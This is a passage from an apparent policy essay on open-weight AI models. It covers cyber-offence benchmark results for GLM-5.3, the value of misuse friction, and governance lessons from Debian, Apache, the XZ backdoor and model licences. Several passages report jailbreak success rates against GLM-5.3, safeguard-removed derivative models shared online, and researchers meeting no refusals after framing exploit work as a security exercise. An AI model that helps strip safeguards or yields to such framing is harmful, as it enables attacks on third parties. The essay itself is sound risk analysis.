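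The judgement about software flaws is now out of date. *Open weights, no brakes* (Jeroen Vonk, 2026) gives the figures from Anthropic's study. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks that involved taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, scored zero. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance.

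The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap. According to Vonk, CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best US models and gave the model 61.1% on ExploitBench, where the best US score was 100%. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits in each attempt.

Other tests confirm that the abilities are real but uneven. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether the model could exploit flaws in the days or weeks between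 the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the published fixes and compromised all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using about $1,000 of computing for each. An attacker could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a web page the model had built. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after the researchers had spent around $100,000.

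Estimating marginal risk from such results requires a baseline for comparison. GLM-5.3 adds no ability that the best closed models lack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier.

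For an attacker, GLM-5.3 is better compared with the open models already available than with the best closed models, which criminals can't freely use for attacks. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique, but the same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes that model as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. GLM-5.2 failed every control-taking task in Anthropic's test, so GLM-5.3 added a good deal to what open models could do. Vonk rightly notes that Anthropic profits when people distrust open models, but CAISI and Irregular also rated GLM-5.3 the strongest at hacking of the open models they had tested.

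Attackers have other options too. Researchers can already find many of the same bugs without advanced models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), though people with no security training are less able to. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 also helps defenders, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models favour attack or defence overall.

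There is not yet much evidence of damage on a new scale. In the early autumn, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued that if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden break. A rush of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it. The disclosures are hard to interpret because defenders looking for flaws to fix will also raise the number. Lambert adds that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for instance, a hacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

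Judging releases by their marginal risk can mislead when many developers do it in turn. Once GLM-5.3's weights are public, releasing an equal or slightly better model adds little danger. If ten developers each go a little further than the last, each can truthfully say that its own release added little risk, even though the combined increase is large. A norm based on marginal risk therefore needs to compare each release with a fixed baseline as well as with last month's models.

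### Does friction help?

Friction is anything that makes misuse take more work without making it impossible, such as built-in refusals, gated downloads, or the removal of ready-made derivative models. Its defenders say it deters casual misusers, while sceptics reply that determined ones get through anyway. Both can be right, so the value of friction depends on how much of the harm each group causes.

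Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model. Of these, 950 are casual and would do 1 unit of harm each, and 50 are determined and would do 100 units each. Friction that stops every casual misuser cuts the number of misusers by 95% but the harm by only 16%. If all 1,000 did the same amount of harm, the same friction would cut the harm by 95% too.

Cyberattacks probably look more like the first case, since one skilled group can attack thousands of targets. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, says that offering safeguard-removed models to everyone creates obvious risks. Stokel-Walker notes that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that distributing such models on a mass scale is different. Hugging Face took down one GLM-5.3 derivative marketed for offensive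 hacking. But Vonk reports that modified versions were online within days of GLM-5.3's release, so anyone who couldn't get one version could look for another.

GLM-5.3 is somewhat harder for attackers to use because it needs data-centre hardware, although Vonk points out that they can rent it. In the Firefox experiments, Ament and colleagues described the task as a security exercise and met no refusals from any provider, including Z.ai. They set out to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but they spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment, before they could attack each version for about $1,000. That initial cost would still put off many amateurs.

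The distinction between casual and determined misusers is also changing. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, June 2026) reported researchers' concerns that advanced hacking abilities were becoming much cheaper and easier to get. People who wanted to attack a company but lacked the skill used to be stuck. As models take over the technical work, they need only money and patience, so friction that consists mainly of technical difficulty will stop fewer of them.

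The case for friction is stronger with sexual deepfakes. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate can do severe harm without skill or persistence, but may be acting on impulse and give up if no ready-made adapter is at hand. Removing such adapters from a site could prevent much of this harm, provided the teenager doesn't find the same one elsewhere.

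## What open-source software communities have been able to enforce

Open-source software is the closest precedent for model sharing. Its developers publish code that anyone can copy, change and pass on, and many of them are volunteers who have never met. Some projects have maintained rules for decades without a regulator. Hugging Face and its users adopted many open-source practices, including public repositories, proposed changes that an owner can accept or refuse, and standard licences.

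### What a project controls

A software project keeps its code in a repository, which records every change and who made it. Anyone can read a public repository, but only a few people (committers or maintainers) can add changes to the official version. Everyone else sends them proposed changes, called patches. The committers can accept a patch, ask for improvements or ignore it, and they can take commit access away from a colleague who abuses it.

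A project also decides what goes into a release, the packaged version that most people install. Debian, a free Linux-based operating system, bundles thousands of programs from other projects, called "upstream". Debian can't tell an upstream project how to write its code, but it can leave a program out or ship a modified copy.

A project's name is a separate source of power because the project or its foundation can own it as a trademark. In 2006 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, objected to Debian distributing a modified Firefox under the Firefox name. Debian stopped using the name but kept distributing the modified browser, which it called Iceweasel for about ten years.

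Anyone who dislikes a project's decisions can fork it, which means copying the code and developing it independently under other rules. In 2014 Debian's technical committee chose systemd, a program that starts and manages other programs, as the default. Some opponents copied the whole operating system, removed systemd and published the result as Devuan. The threat of a fork restrains a project's leaders, since contributors who object to a rule can leave and take the code with them. Forking also lets someone the project expels continue working on the same code under a different name.

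Forking is difficult, though, because a fork starts without the original project's name, its servers, or most of its users and maintainers, and someone has to keep fixing its bugs for years. This is probably why most people who lose an argument stay with the original project.

### How Debian makes its rules

In its early years, Debian had no written rules about who was in charge. The founder listened to contributors before deciding. When he left in 1996, he chose a successor, who began calling himself president and proposed an elected board of directors. Several developers thought he was taking too much control and persuaded him to withdraw from the project's first election. *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* (O'Mahony and Ferraro, 2007) reconstructs these events from interviews, election platforms, meeting notes and 17,317 messages to Debian's mailing list. Under the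 next leader, the developers debated a constitution on the list, and 357 of them ratified it.

Debian's constitution created an elected leader with limited power. The leader is supposed to follow the consensus, has no more say than any other developer over what goes into the code, and shares power with a technical committee. The developers can overrule or recall the leader by a general resolution, a vote open to all of them. The table shows who decides what under the current version, ratified in March 2022 (Debian, 2022).

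| Decision | Who makes it | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|
| How to do one's own work for Debian | The individual developer | None |
| Overrule a developer on a technical matter | The technical committee | 3 to 1 |
| Admit or expel a developer | Delegates whom the leader appoints | None |
| Reverse a decision by the leader or a delegate | All developers, by general resolution | Simple majority |
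| Reverse a decision by the technical committee | All developers, by general resolution | 2 to 1 |
| Change the constitution or Debian's founding commitments | All developers, by general resolution | 3 to 1 |

Six developers, a proposer and five sponsors, are enough to put a resolution to the vote, but the developers used general resolutions only five times in the eight years that O'Mahony and Ferraro examined. One of these was a failed attempt in 2006 to recall the leader. The dispute stayed within the procedure, which O'Mahony and Ferraro take as a sign that members had come to accept the system.

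Debian's members wanted more leadership than they had first said. No candidate who promised a hands-off approach won an election between 1999 and 2006. But members also rejected a candidate who, in 2001, proposed automated tools to track developers' activity and remove those who no longer contributed. Debian never adopted the plan.

Debian's constitution forbids members to work actively against decisions the project has properly made, but it doesn't oblige anyone to do any work. The project can therefore stop a developer from uploading a package, but it can't order anyone to test one. This limit matters for model sharing because the first of the five norms, assessing risks before release, takes a good deal of extra work.

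O'Mahony and Ferraro chose Debian because it had lasted a long time and survived several changes of leader, so it is evidence that volunteers can build such a system, but not that they usually do. Mateos-Garcia and Steinmueller (2023), in *The institutions of open source software*, argue that the same institutions that helped Debian grow also led to conflicts over its purpose. Debian also depends partly on the legal system. It can't own property in most countries, so outside organisations, such as a US non-profit called Software in the Public Interest, hold its money and other assets.

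According to *The emergence of governance norms in volunteer driven open source communities*, implicit norms make it harder for newcomers to join and give established contributors ways to block decisions they dislike. The paper also describes a tension between volunteers' wish to keep authority with individual contributors and the effective decision-making and policing needed to protect that arrangement. Any group of model sharers would face the same tension.

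Prominent projects increasingly put their rules in writing. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (2025) describes how many have settled on a file called GOVERNANCE.md, which they keep next to the code and revise the same way. AI software communities also write down their rules. *From Collaboration to Regulation* (2026) examined 109 documents from three deep-learning frameworks, the software used to build and train models. All three had rules about workflow, such as how to submit a change, but they differed widely on hierarchy.

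### A rule that reviewers could not check

In August 2026, Debian's developers voted on whether contributors could use large language models in their work for the project. One developer, Matthias Geiger, proposed adding a ban to the Social Contract, one of Debian's founding documents. Geiger argued that the copyright status of the models' output was unclear, that the output was often wrong, that checking it wore out reviewers, and that AI companies collecting training data had knocked some of Debian's servers offline.

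The ban fell far short of the 3 to 1 majority needed to change the Social Contract. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) records 144 voters ranking it above "none of the above" and 257 ranking it below, when it needed 301 of those 401 votes. The winning option neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. It makes contributors answerable for whatever they submit, and it encourages but does not require them to disclose AI assistance. It won by 203 votes to 148 against an option that required disclosure.

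Geiger admitted that enforcing Debian's proposed LLM ban could be hard and would rely on good faith. Supporters of another option called a ban unenforceable. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that a maintainer who reads a proposed change can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Even the ban's supporters had no detection method to offer. It is unclear how many votes the difficulty of enforcement decided, because many developers also find the tools useful.

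Geiger's text also exempted upstream projects, so code written with a language model could still have entered Debian through the programs it bundles. Debian would have had to drop a large amount of software to exclude such code.

A proposal from the previous year would have been easier to enforce. Mo Zhou, another developer, wanted to keep AI models out of the main section of Debian's archive unless their makers had released the original training data. Zhou withdrew the proposal before a vote, as Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records. If it had passed, a reviewer could have looked for the data and refused any package without it. Developers elsewhere could still have published such models.

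Some safety norms for models resemble Zhou's proposal, and others resemble Geiger's. A host can check that a model has a model card, but not that the uploader ran the tests the card describes.

### What the Apache Incubator studies found

Debian is a single project, but the Apache Software Foundation, a US non-profit, supports hundreds, which lets researchers compare successes with failures. Since 2002, new projects have had to pass through its Incubator, usually for one to three years, where mentors teach them Apache's methods. A project graduates if it has made at least two releases, complies with the Apache licence and has committers from at least three organisations. Otherwise it may retire, leaving the Incubator without becoming an Apache project.

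Apache requires projects to discuss almost everything on public mailing lists, where members also vote on releases. A typical vote stays open for 72 hours and passes if a majority approves, including at least three members of the project's management committee. In July 2011, the developers of the HCatalog project checked the installation process before their first release vote and found that files and features were missing. They fixed the problems, approved the release with four votes and sent it to the leaders of Apache's Incubator for a second approval. Apache can insist on these checks because the release will carry its name.

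In *Open Source Software Sustainability*, Yin, Chakraborti and colleagues (2022) compared 204 projects that graduated with 49 that retired. They trained a language model to search 1.2 million emails for sentences that stated a rule or norm. They also mapped who replied to whom and who changed which files. Mentors, committers and other contributors all wrote more of these sentences in the projects that graduated. The number of people taking part in email discussions also grew over the first six months in those projects, while it hardly changed in the retired ones.

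The larger number of sentences about rules in projects that graduated is weaker evidence for talking about rules than it seems. Yin and colleagues did not divide the number of sentences by the total number of emails. The projects that graduated were larger and had more email, so they would probably have had more sentences on almost any subject. In a test, about a third of the sentences the model picked out were not rules. The researchers also found that changes in the amount of rule talk helped predict later changes in who worked on which files, but their statistical test could not show whether those later changes were for the better or whether the talk caused them.

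In a later study, *Do We Run How We Say We Run?*, Chakraborti, Atkisson and colleagues (2023) examined whether Apache projects do what the written policies say. They broke the policies down into 422 rules and matched them with routine activities that developers had described in the emails of 208 projects. This gave them 42 topics that appeared in both the rules and the activities. For each topic, they counted the rules and activities and measured how closely the descriptions of the activities resembled the rules.

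Where Apache had more rules on a topic, developers described their activities in terms much closer to those rules (a correlation of 0.744). The number of rules was only weakly correlated with how much effort developers spent on the topic (0.23), and that could easily be due to chance. Much of their daily organising concerned patches, builds and bugs, where Apache has few rules. So developers seem to respect detailed policies when they apply, and otherwise do whatever the work requires. The evidence that they respect policies is indirect, because people can describe a task in a rule's own terms without fully following the rule.

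Written policy had little connection with success. Projects did no better if they put more effort into the topics Apache regulates most heavily, such as licensing and committees, or followed its wording on them more closely. Projects were more likely to graduate if they routinely handled patches and followed the voting procedures. Those with a lot of activity around reports to the Incubator were less likely to graduate, probably because Apache asks struggling projects to report more often. The paperwork can also do harm. A small project called Apache Gossip had trouble keeping up with the reports and eventually retired.

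The two studies are compatible. Yin and colleagues counted every rule that people mentioned, including those a project had made for itself, whereas Chakraborti and colleagues looked at Apache's formal policies and accounted for each project's size and activity. The most likely explanation is that active projects both organise themselves and survive, and that giving a weak project more rules doesn't make it active. *Incubation and Beyond* (2025) supports this explanation. It reports that retired projects also had Apache's mentoring, and that some projects that bypassed the Incubator found other ways to sustain themselves.

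Lessons from one open-source foundation may not hold even at a similar one. In *Multi-Ecosystem Modeling of OSS Project Sustainability*, Ashok, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models to forecast whether a project would graduate or retire, based on its network of contributors. They measured accuracy with a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 100. A model trained on Apache projects scored 95.6 on other Apache projects. On projects from the Eclipse Foundation, which runs a similar programme, the best model trained on Apache scored 70.6. Guessing that every Eclipse project would graduate would have scored about 83, because 142 of the 161 in the sample did. The sample contains few retired projects because the researchers had no usable code history for 164 of the 183 Eclipse projects that retired. Apache's experience is probably a poor guide to Hugging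 Face as well, if it is a poor guide to Eclipse.

All these projects had also chosen to apply to a foundation, and Apache awards graduation partly for following its rules, so some of the link between rules and success is built in. Most open-source projects never get that far. Yin and colleagues cite work by Charles Schweik and Robert English, who studied projects on the hosting site SourceForge, for the figure that more than 80% of projects are abandoned. In Yin and colleagues' own sample, only 19% retired, but that figure covers just the incubation period.

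The studies measure whether a project survives, not whether its software hurts anyone. They would count a well-run project with regular releases and a diverse group of committers as a success even if its main users were spammers.

### A banned university and a false maintainer

Two attacks on well-known projects tested whether maintainers could protect their own code. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send Linux kernel maintainers patches that looked like small fixes but were meant to introduce security flaws. The researchers wanted to find out whether such flaws could get past review, and they had not asked the maintainers for consent.

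In April 2021 another member of the same research group submitted a series of useless patches to the kernel. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, suspected another experiment. He announced a ban on contributions from the whole university and proposed removing its earlier ones. Within days the university suspended the research, and the researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

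Kernel developers then reviewed 435 earlier changes from the university. They found 349 were correct and 39 still needed fixing. Most of the others had already been repaired or no longer mattered. The kernel's Technical Advisory Board concluded that maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid patch in the 2020 experiment. It asked the university to have experienced developers check future patches before submitting them.

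The ban was quick and needed no court, but it also punished students and staff who had nothing to do with the experiment. The first penalty was also the harshest available, whereas Ostrom found that lasting commons usually start with a mild one. The ban worked because the university had a reputation to protect and its researchers wanted to keep contributing under their own names.

The second attacker was anonymous and so had no reputation at stake. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, and for years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone. In late 2021 someone calling themselves Jia Tan began to send useful patches. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan gradually became a co-maintainer, and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden backdoor.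 On some systems, it would have let anyone with a specific secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers. Part of the attack was in the release files but not in the public repository, where other developers might have noticed it.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring a database's performance on a development version of Debian when he noticed that SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024. Debian, Fedora and other distributions quickly went back to safe versions. The backdoor had reached several development versions, but not the stable releases that most servers run.

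The open code allowed Freund, a stranger to the project, to investigate, and Debian's practice of trying out new packages before they reach a stable release limited the damage. But the discovery was largely luck. Jia Tan got commit access the ordinary way, by doing good work for roughly a year, and nobody has publicly established who was behind the name. Losing that access was no great punishment for someone who had only wanted it for the attack. People who upload models under pseudonyms are harder to punish for the same reason. A suspicious model would also be harder to investigate, because nobody can read its weights line by line as a programmer reads code.

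### Malicious packages and unsafe model files

Package registries resemble Hugging Face more than Debian does. Programmers download ready-made code from them, chiefly from npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and anyone can upload a package without prior review. Attackers use this to spread malware, often under a name one typo away from a popular package's.

Package registries remove malware when they find it, and hardly anyone objects, but they have not always been quick. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Marc Ohm and colleagues, 2020) studied 174 malicious packages and found they had been available for an average of 209 days before anyone publicly reported them. The response can be much faster when an attack is spreading visibly. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud stole developers' login details and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. GitHub, the Microsoft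 subsidiary that runs npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages.

Open-source software communities set their own bans on malware. These bans have wide support because malware harms the people who download the packages. Those people complain, security companies look for malware on their behalf, and honest uploaders lose nothing under the bans.

Model files had a similar weakness. For years, most developers who used Python saved their models in a format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, and these can include an instruction to run any program. Opening a malicious pickle file may therefore give an attacker control of the computer before the model runs. In early 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face with malicious code in them.

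Hugging Face introduced a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file lists the names, sizes and positions of the model's arrays of numbers, followed by the arrays themselves. The format has no place for instructions, so loading a file doesn't run any code from it. Trail of Bits, a security company, reviewed the format in 2023 and found no flaw that would let an attacker run code. Hugging Face then made it the default in its own software.

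The move away from pickle is well advanced but incomplete. In *PickleBall* (2025), Andreas Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used the format. Old pickle files stay online, and some software is still written to load them.

Safetensors spread without penalties because people who open only safetensors files are protected from hidden code in the weights, even if everyone else keeps using pickle. The files also tend to load faster, and Hugging Face supplies an automatic conversion tool. Once many downloaders prefer the format, uploaders have a reason to supply it. Safetensors is therefore a convention in the sense used here, though a dominant company did a lot to establish it by making it the default.

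The registries and safetensors both support the earlier prediction that people who share models would readily act against malicious code because it harms them. However, safetensors protects only the downloader's computer. A model with its safeguards removed still works in the new format, as does an adapter for making deepfakes.

### What carries over to models

Debian, Apache and the Linux kernel all enforce their rules by refusing a patch, a package, a release or the use of a name. They don't try to control what people do with the software afterwards, and their licences let anyone use it for any purpose. Copyleft licences still apply to forks, but they regulate how people share the code, not what they use it for.

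Risk assessment before release is the safety norm that fits this method best. A group that builds a model together could require a vote and a set of tests before publishing, much as Apache does. But companies make most of the leading open-weight models, and no outside committee can refuse a release by Alibaba or Z.ai, or require them to filter their training data. A host decides what to accept, so it can require labels and gates, but only for the copies on its own site.

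Enforcing the norms on safeguards and sexual deepfakes would require controlling forks and use, which software projects have hardly attempted. Forks of software projects are unusual and often follow a quarrel, but derivatives are routine in model sharing. Someone who removes a model's refusals doesn't need commit access or have to submit a patch that others could reject.

Leaving an open-weight AI community is easier than leaving an open-source software project. Someone who forks an operating system takes on years of maintenance, which gives the original project some hold over its members. A model's weights are complete on the day of release. A modifier can fine-tune them once and upload the result, which will still work years later without maintenance. When the developer publishes a better model, the modifier can download that too. Exclusion therefore harms a modifier much less than it harms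 a programmer, except where a host controls access to an audience or to income.

A curated collection might still be useful. A group of developers could run something like Debian for models, accepting only derivatives that keep their safeguards and come with test results. Businesses might prefer it because somebody has checked what is in it, which is why many of them use Debian. It could make careful practice normal among modifiers who want professional users and a good reputation. It would do little about people who want a model without safeguards, because they would get one elsewhere.

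Model hosts differ from package registries in that their users have less reason to report harmful files. Someone who installs malware by mistake has every reason to report it, while someone who downloads a model with its safeguards removed gets what they wanted. Anyone the model later harms may never learn which file was involved or where it came from.

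## Licences that restrict how a model is used

Open-source licences let people use software for any purpose, but many model developers have written safety norms into their licences. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted the licences of 605,367 models and found that 19% of the models had a licence designed for machine learning. These licences often forbid particular uses.

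A licence can make a norm legally enforceable because copying a protected work requires the copyright owner's permission. The licence grants that permission on conditions the owner chooses. Someone who breaks a condition is copying without permission, so the owner can ask a court to stop them and award damages. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court confirmed that this applies to open-source licences.

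A licence can also be a contract if both sides have agreed to it, and either can then sue the other for breaking a promise. Under both theories, the claim normally belongs to whoever granted the licence. So a woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake usually can't sue under the model's licence, even if it bans what the user did to her.

### Copyleft and use restrictions

Copyleft licences require people who pass software on to share its source code under the same terms. The best known is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers Linux. A company can modify a GPL program and run it privately for any purpose without telling anyone. It has to share the source code only if it distributes the program, for instance inside a router.

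Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) borrow the idea of passing terms on, but use it to restrict what people do with a model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur et al., 2026) describes RAIL as open-source licensing with added bans on uses such as surveillance or generating misinformation. BLOOM and Stable Diffusion came out under RAIL licences in 2022. Stable Diffusion's licence prohibits harassing or defaming people, exploiting minors and giving medical advice, among other things. Anyone who distributes a derivative must impose the same restrictions on the next user, but doesn't have to publish training data or code.

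Meta's licence for its Llama models includes an acceptable use policy that bans, among other things, military uses and the creation of malware. The licence also has terms that protect Meta's business, so somebody can breach it without doing anything dangerous. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when a Llama version came out need separate permission, and products built on the models must display the words "Built with Llama".

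### Binding a stranger

Laufer and colleagues quote a clause in Google's licence for Gemma, its family of open models, that requires distributors to give "all third party recipients of Gemma or Model Derivatives" a copy of the licence. The licence also restricts sexually explicit content. Someone could accept these terms, fine-tune Gemma and upload the result, and a stranger could then download that derivative and use it to write pornography.

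Someone who downloads a modified version of a Google model is probably bound by contract to Google's licence agreement if the modifier included it and the downloader had to accept it first. US courts usually enforce terms that a person has clicked to accept, but they are much less willing to enforce terms behind a link that the person had no reason to notice. If the modifier left out the agreement and labelled the modified model "MIT", a licence with no use restrictions, the downloader never agreed to Google's terms. Google could then sue the modifier for breach of contract, but not the downloader.

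Google could instead claim copyright infringement, which doesn't require the stranger to have agreed to anything. The modifier can't give away rights that Google kept, so the stranger's copy may be unauthorised whatever its label says. But copyright owners control copying, adaptation and distribution, and have no general right to decide what people do with a copy. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about software that played World of Warcraft automatically, a US appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights. Copyleft easily meets this test because its main condition concerns distribution, but a ban on using a model to write pornography might not. Google would also have to find out what the stranger was doing on a private computer.

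### Whether copyright protects weights

A more basic weakness of the copyright claim is that no court has settled whether copyright protects weights. US law requires a human author, as an appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture that its owner said a machine had made on its own. An automatic procedure, not a person, sets the individual numbers in a model, adjusting them to reduce the model's errors. The cost of training doesn't help the claim either, because the US Supreme Court held in 1991 that the effort of compiling a telephone directory did not entitle it to copyright.

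Developers can argue that weights have human authors, because people choose the data, the model's structure and the goal of training, and these choices shape the result. US law also defines a computer program broadly, as instructions used "directly or indirectly" in a computer to bring about a result, which might cover weights. But shaping a result doesn't always make someone its author. In 2011 a US appeals court refused copyright protection for a wildflower garden in Chicago, partly because its appearance owed so much to nature. Weights seem closer to the garden than to ordinary code, though a court could well disagree. European law separately protects some databases that took substantial investment to assemble, but it is unclear whether weights qualify.

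Licences are even harder to apply to adapters. A LoRA file contains none of the original weights, so someone who shares only the adapter isn't distributing a copy of the developer's file. The developer would have to argue that the adapter is legally an adaptation of the model, or rely on a contract with the adapter's maker.

A doubtful copyright claim can still have practical effects. After the weights of the first Llama model leaked in March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a tool for downloading them, and GitHub took the tool down. Hosts have a legal incentive to act on such notices before a judge has considered the claim. When the Open Source Initiative defined open-source AI in 2024, it deliberately left open whether weights are free by nature or need a licence to make them so.

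### How copyleft became enforceable

Copyleft was also untested at first. In 2004 Harald Welte, a German programmer who had helped write the Linux firewall software Netfilter, founded gpl-violations.org to pursue companies that shipped GPL software without its source code. That year a Munich court upheld an order against the networking company Sitecom, one of the first court decisions in the world to enforce the GPL. The Free Software Foundation Europe credits Welte's enforcement with making OpenWrt, a free operating system for routers, possible (Rijo, 2026, *Harald Welte wins European SFS Award*).

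The first US lawsuit over the GPL followed in 2007, according to FOSS Force (2025). It concerned Monsoon Multimedia's use of BusyBox, a set of small Linux tools, in its devices. The company settled within weeks and agreed to publish the code.

Enforcers also needed rules for themselves. In 2015 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a US non-profit that supports open-source projects, and the Free Software Foundation published principles for community enforcement that put compliance ahead of money and made lawsuits a last resort. Version 2 of the GPL ends a violator's rights automatically, however small the breach. Version 3 restores them to first-time violators who fix the problem within 30 days of a warning. In 2017 many Linux kernel developers promised to give violators the same chance, although the kernel uses version 2. These are graduated sanctions much like the ones Ostrom found.

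Patrick McHardy, a former leader of the Netfilter project, showed why such rules were needed. Contributors to Linux generally keep the copyright in their own code, so any one of them can sue. McHardy pursued companies in Germany over GPL breaches and had them sign promises to pay a penalty for any further breach. If he then found another breach, he could demand the penalty. Critics accused him of enforcing the licence for profit.

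The Netfilter community restrained McHardy, one of its own enforcers, but it took six years and a lawsuit. The Netfilter team suspended him in 2016. In 2018 he withdrew a case against the electronics company Geniatech after judges in Cologne expressed doubts about it. Members of the team sued him in 2020 and announced a settlement in 2022. Under the settlement, decisions about enforcing Netfilter's licence require a majority vote of its core team.

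### The Vizio case

Copyright holders brought the cases above, but the Software Freedom Conservancy wants people who buy a product to be able to enforce the GPL too. It bought Vizio televisions from 2018 onwards and asked for the source code of the Linux-based software inside. heise online's *TV Software* reports that Vizio repeatedly sent code that was incomplete or would not compile. The Conservancy sued Vizio in California in October 2021, asking for the code but no money.

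The Conservancy argues that the GPL is a contract between Vizio and the programmers that is meant to benefit buyers. Sonar's *Will the new judicial ruling in the Vizio lawsuit strengthen the GPL* compares this to paying a baker to deliver a cake to your mother, who could sue if it never arrived. In *Is the contract restricted to the buyers*, daroc (2026), an editor at the Linux news site LWN, points out that the Conservancy also argues that it formed a direct contract with Vizio by accepting Vizio's offer to supply the source code.

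In December 2023 the court held that copyright law did not block the contract claim, and let the case continue. heise online treats the early rulings as establishing that buyers can enforce the licence. *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024), by the law firm DLA Piper, says only that the question could go forward, a more cautious reading that later events support.

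On 4 December 2025 Judge Sandy Leal issued a tentative ruling that Vizio owed the Software Freedom Conservancy the code. On 23 December the judge granted a motion by Vizio, finding that the licences do not require a manufacturer to let owners install modified software and keep the television working properly (*Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc*, 2025). The Conservancy warned that others would claim the order went further than it did.

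The law firm Baker Botts reports that in February 2026 the judge ruled that the Vizio case must go to trial, with a buyer's right to sue still in dispute. The court had already cancelled a January trial date. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* gave a new date of 10 August, while the Software Freedom Conservancy lists the trial for "late 2026". On 13 November Rijo still described the suit as ongoing.

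A win for the Conservancy could conceivably help people whom a model harms. California courts ask, among other things, whether a motivating purpose of the contract was to benefit the outsider, and a harassment victim could argue that a ban on harassment exists for their benefit. But they would first have to show that the harasser had accepted the licence, which is the difficulty Google had with the stranger. Stronger enforcement might also discourage people from using the licensed work. Villa (2024), in *Vizio lawsuit part 2*, warns that a win could do the GPL more harm than good, because companies may become warier of using GPL software if it carries more legal risk.

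### No known case over a model's use restrictions

No court is known to have enforced a use restriction against someone who used or modified an open-weight model. Developers may have sent private warnings, which would leave no public record.

A breach of Meta's terms shows how little a developer may be able to do when its licence is broken. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta called the use unauthorised and contrary to its policy, but it announced no legal action. The researchers already had the weights, and a judgment from a Californian court would probably have had little effect on them. Days later, Meta said it would allow US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama, so its ban on military use no longer applied to all militaries.

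Copyleft enforcers have several advantages that developers of open-weight models lack. They can buy a router, examine its software and prove a breach. The seller is usually a company with an address and assets, and it can remedy the breach by publishing the code. People who misuse a model often do so in private and under a pseudonym, and they cannot undo a fraud or a deepfake by publishing anything. Linux also has thousands of contributors who might sue, whereas a model typically has one developer, which may not want to sue its own users.

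### Whether the terms survive copying

Licence restrictions can't influence people who never see them, and some derivatives drop their parent model's restrictions. Laufer and colleagues, who found that about 15% of derivatives change their parent's licence, also arranged the 20 most common licences in an order that 84% of the changes follow, from earlier licences to later ones. Llama and Gemma licences are mostly near the start, and permissive and copyleft licences are near the end. Gemma's licence is most often replaced by Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts use. The 15% average may understate how often restrictive terms disappear, because most models with a stated licence already have a permissive one, which people who modify them have less reason to replace.

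More terms seem to disappear when developers build models into applications. The 2025 study by Jewitt and colleagues searched GitHub for software that used any of 9,112 popular models and checked that the code loaded the model. In 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and an application (35.5%), the application's licence conflicted with the model's. In 84.9% of these conflicts, the model had a machine-learning licence and the application had a permissive one. The table shows how often applications had the same type of licence as the model they used.

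| Model's licence | Applications with the same type of licence |
|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% |
| Copyleft | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% |
| Share-alike (weaker copyleft) | 1.7% |
| Machine-learning, often with use restrictions | 0.4% |

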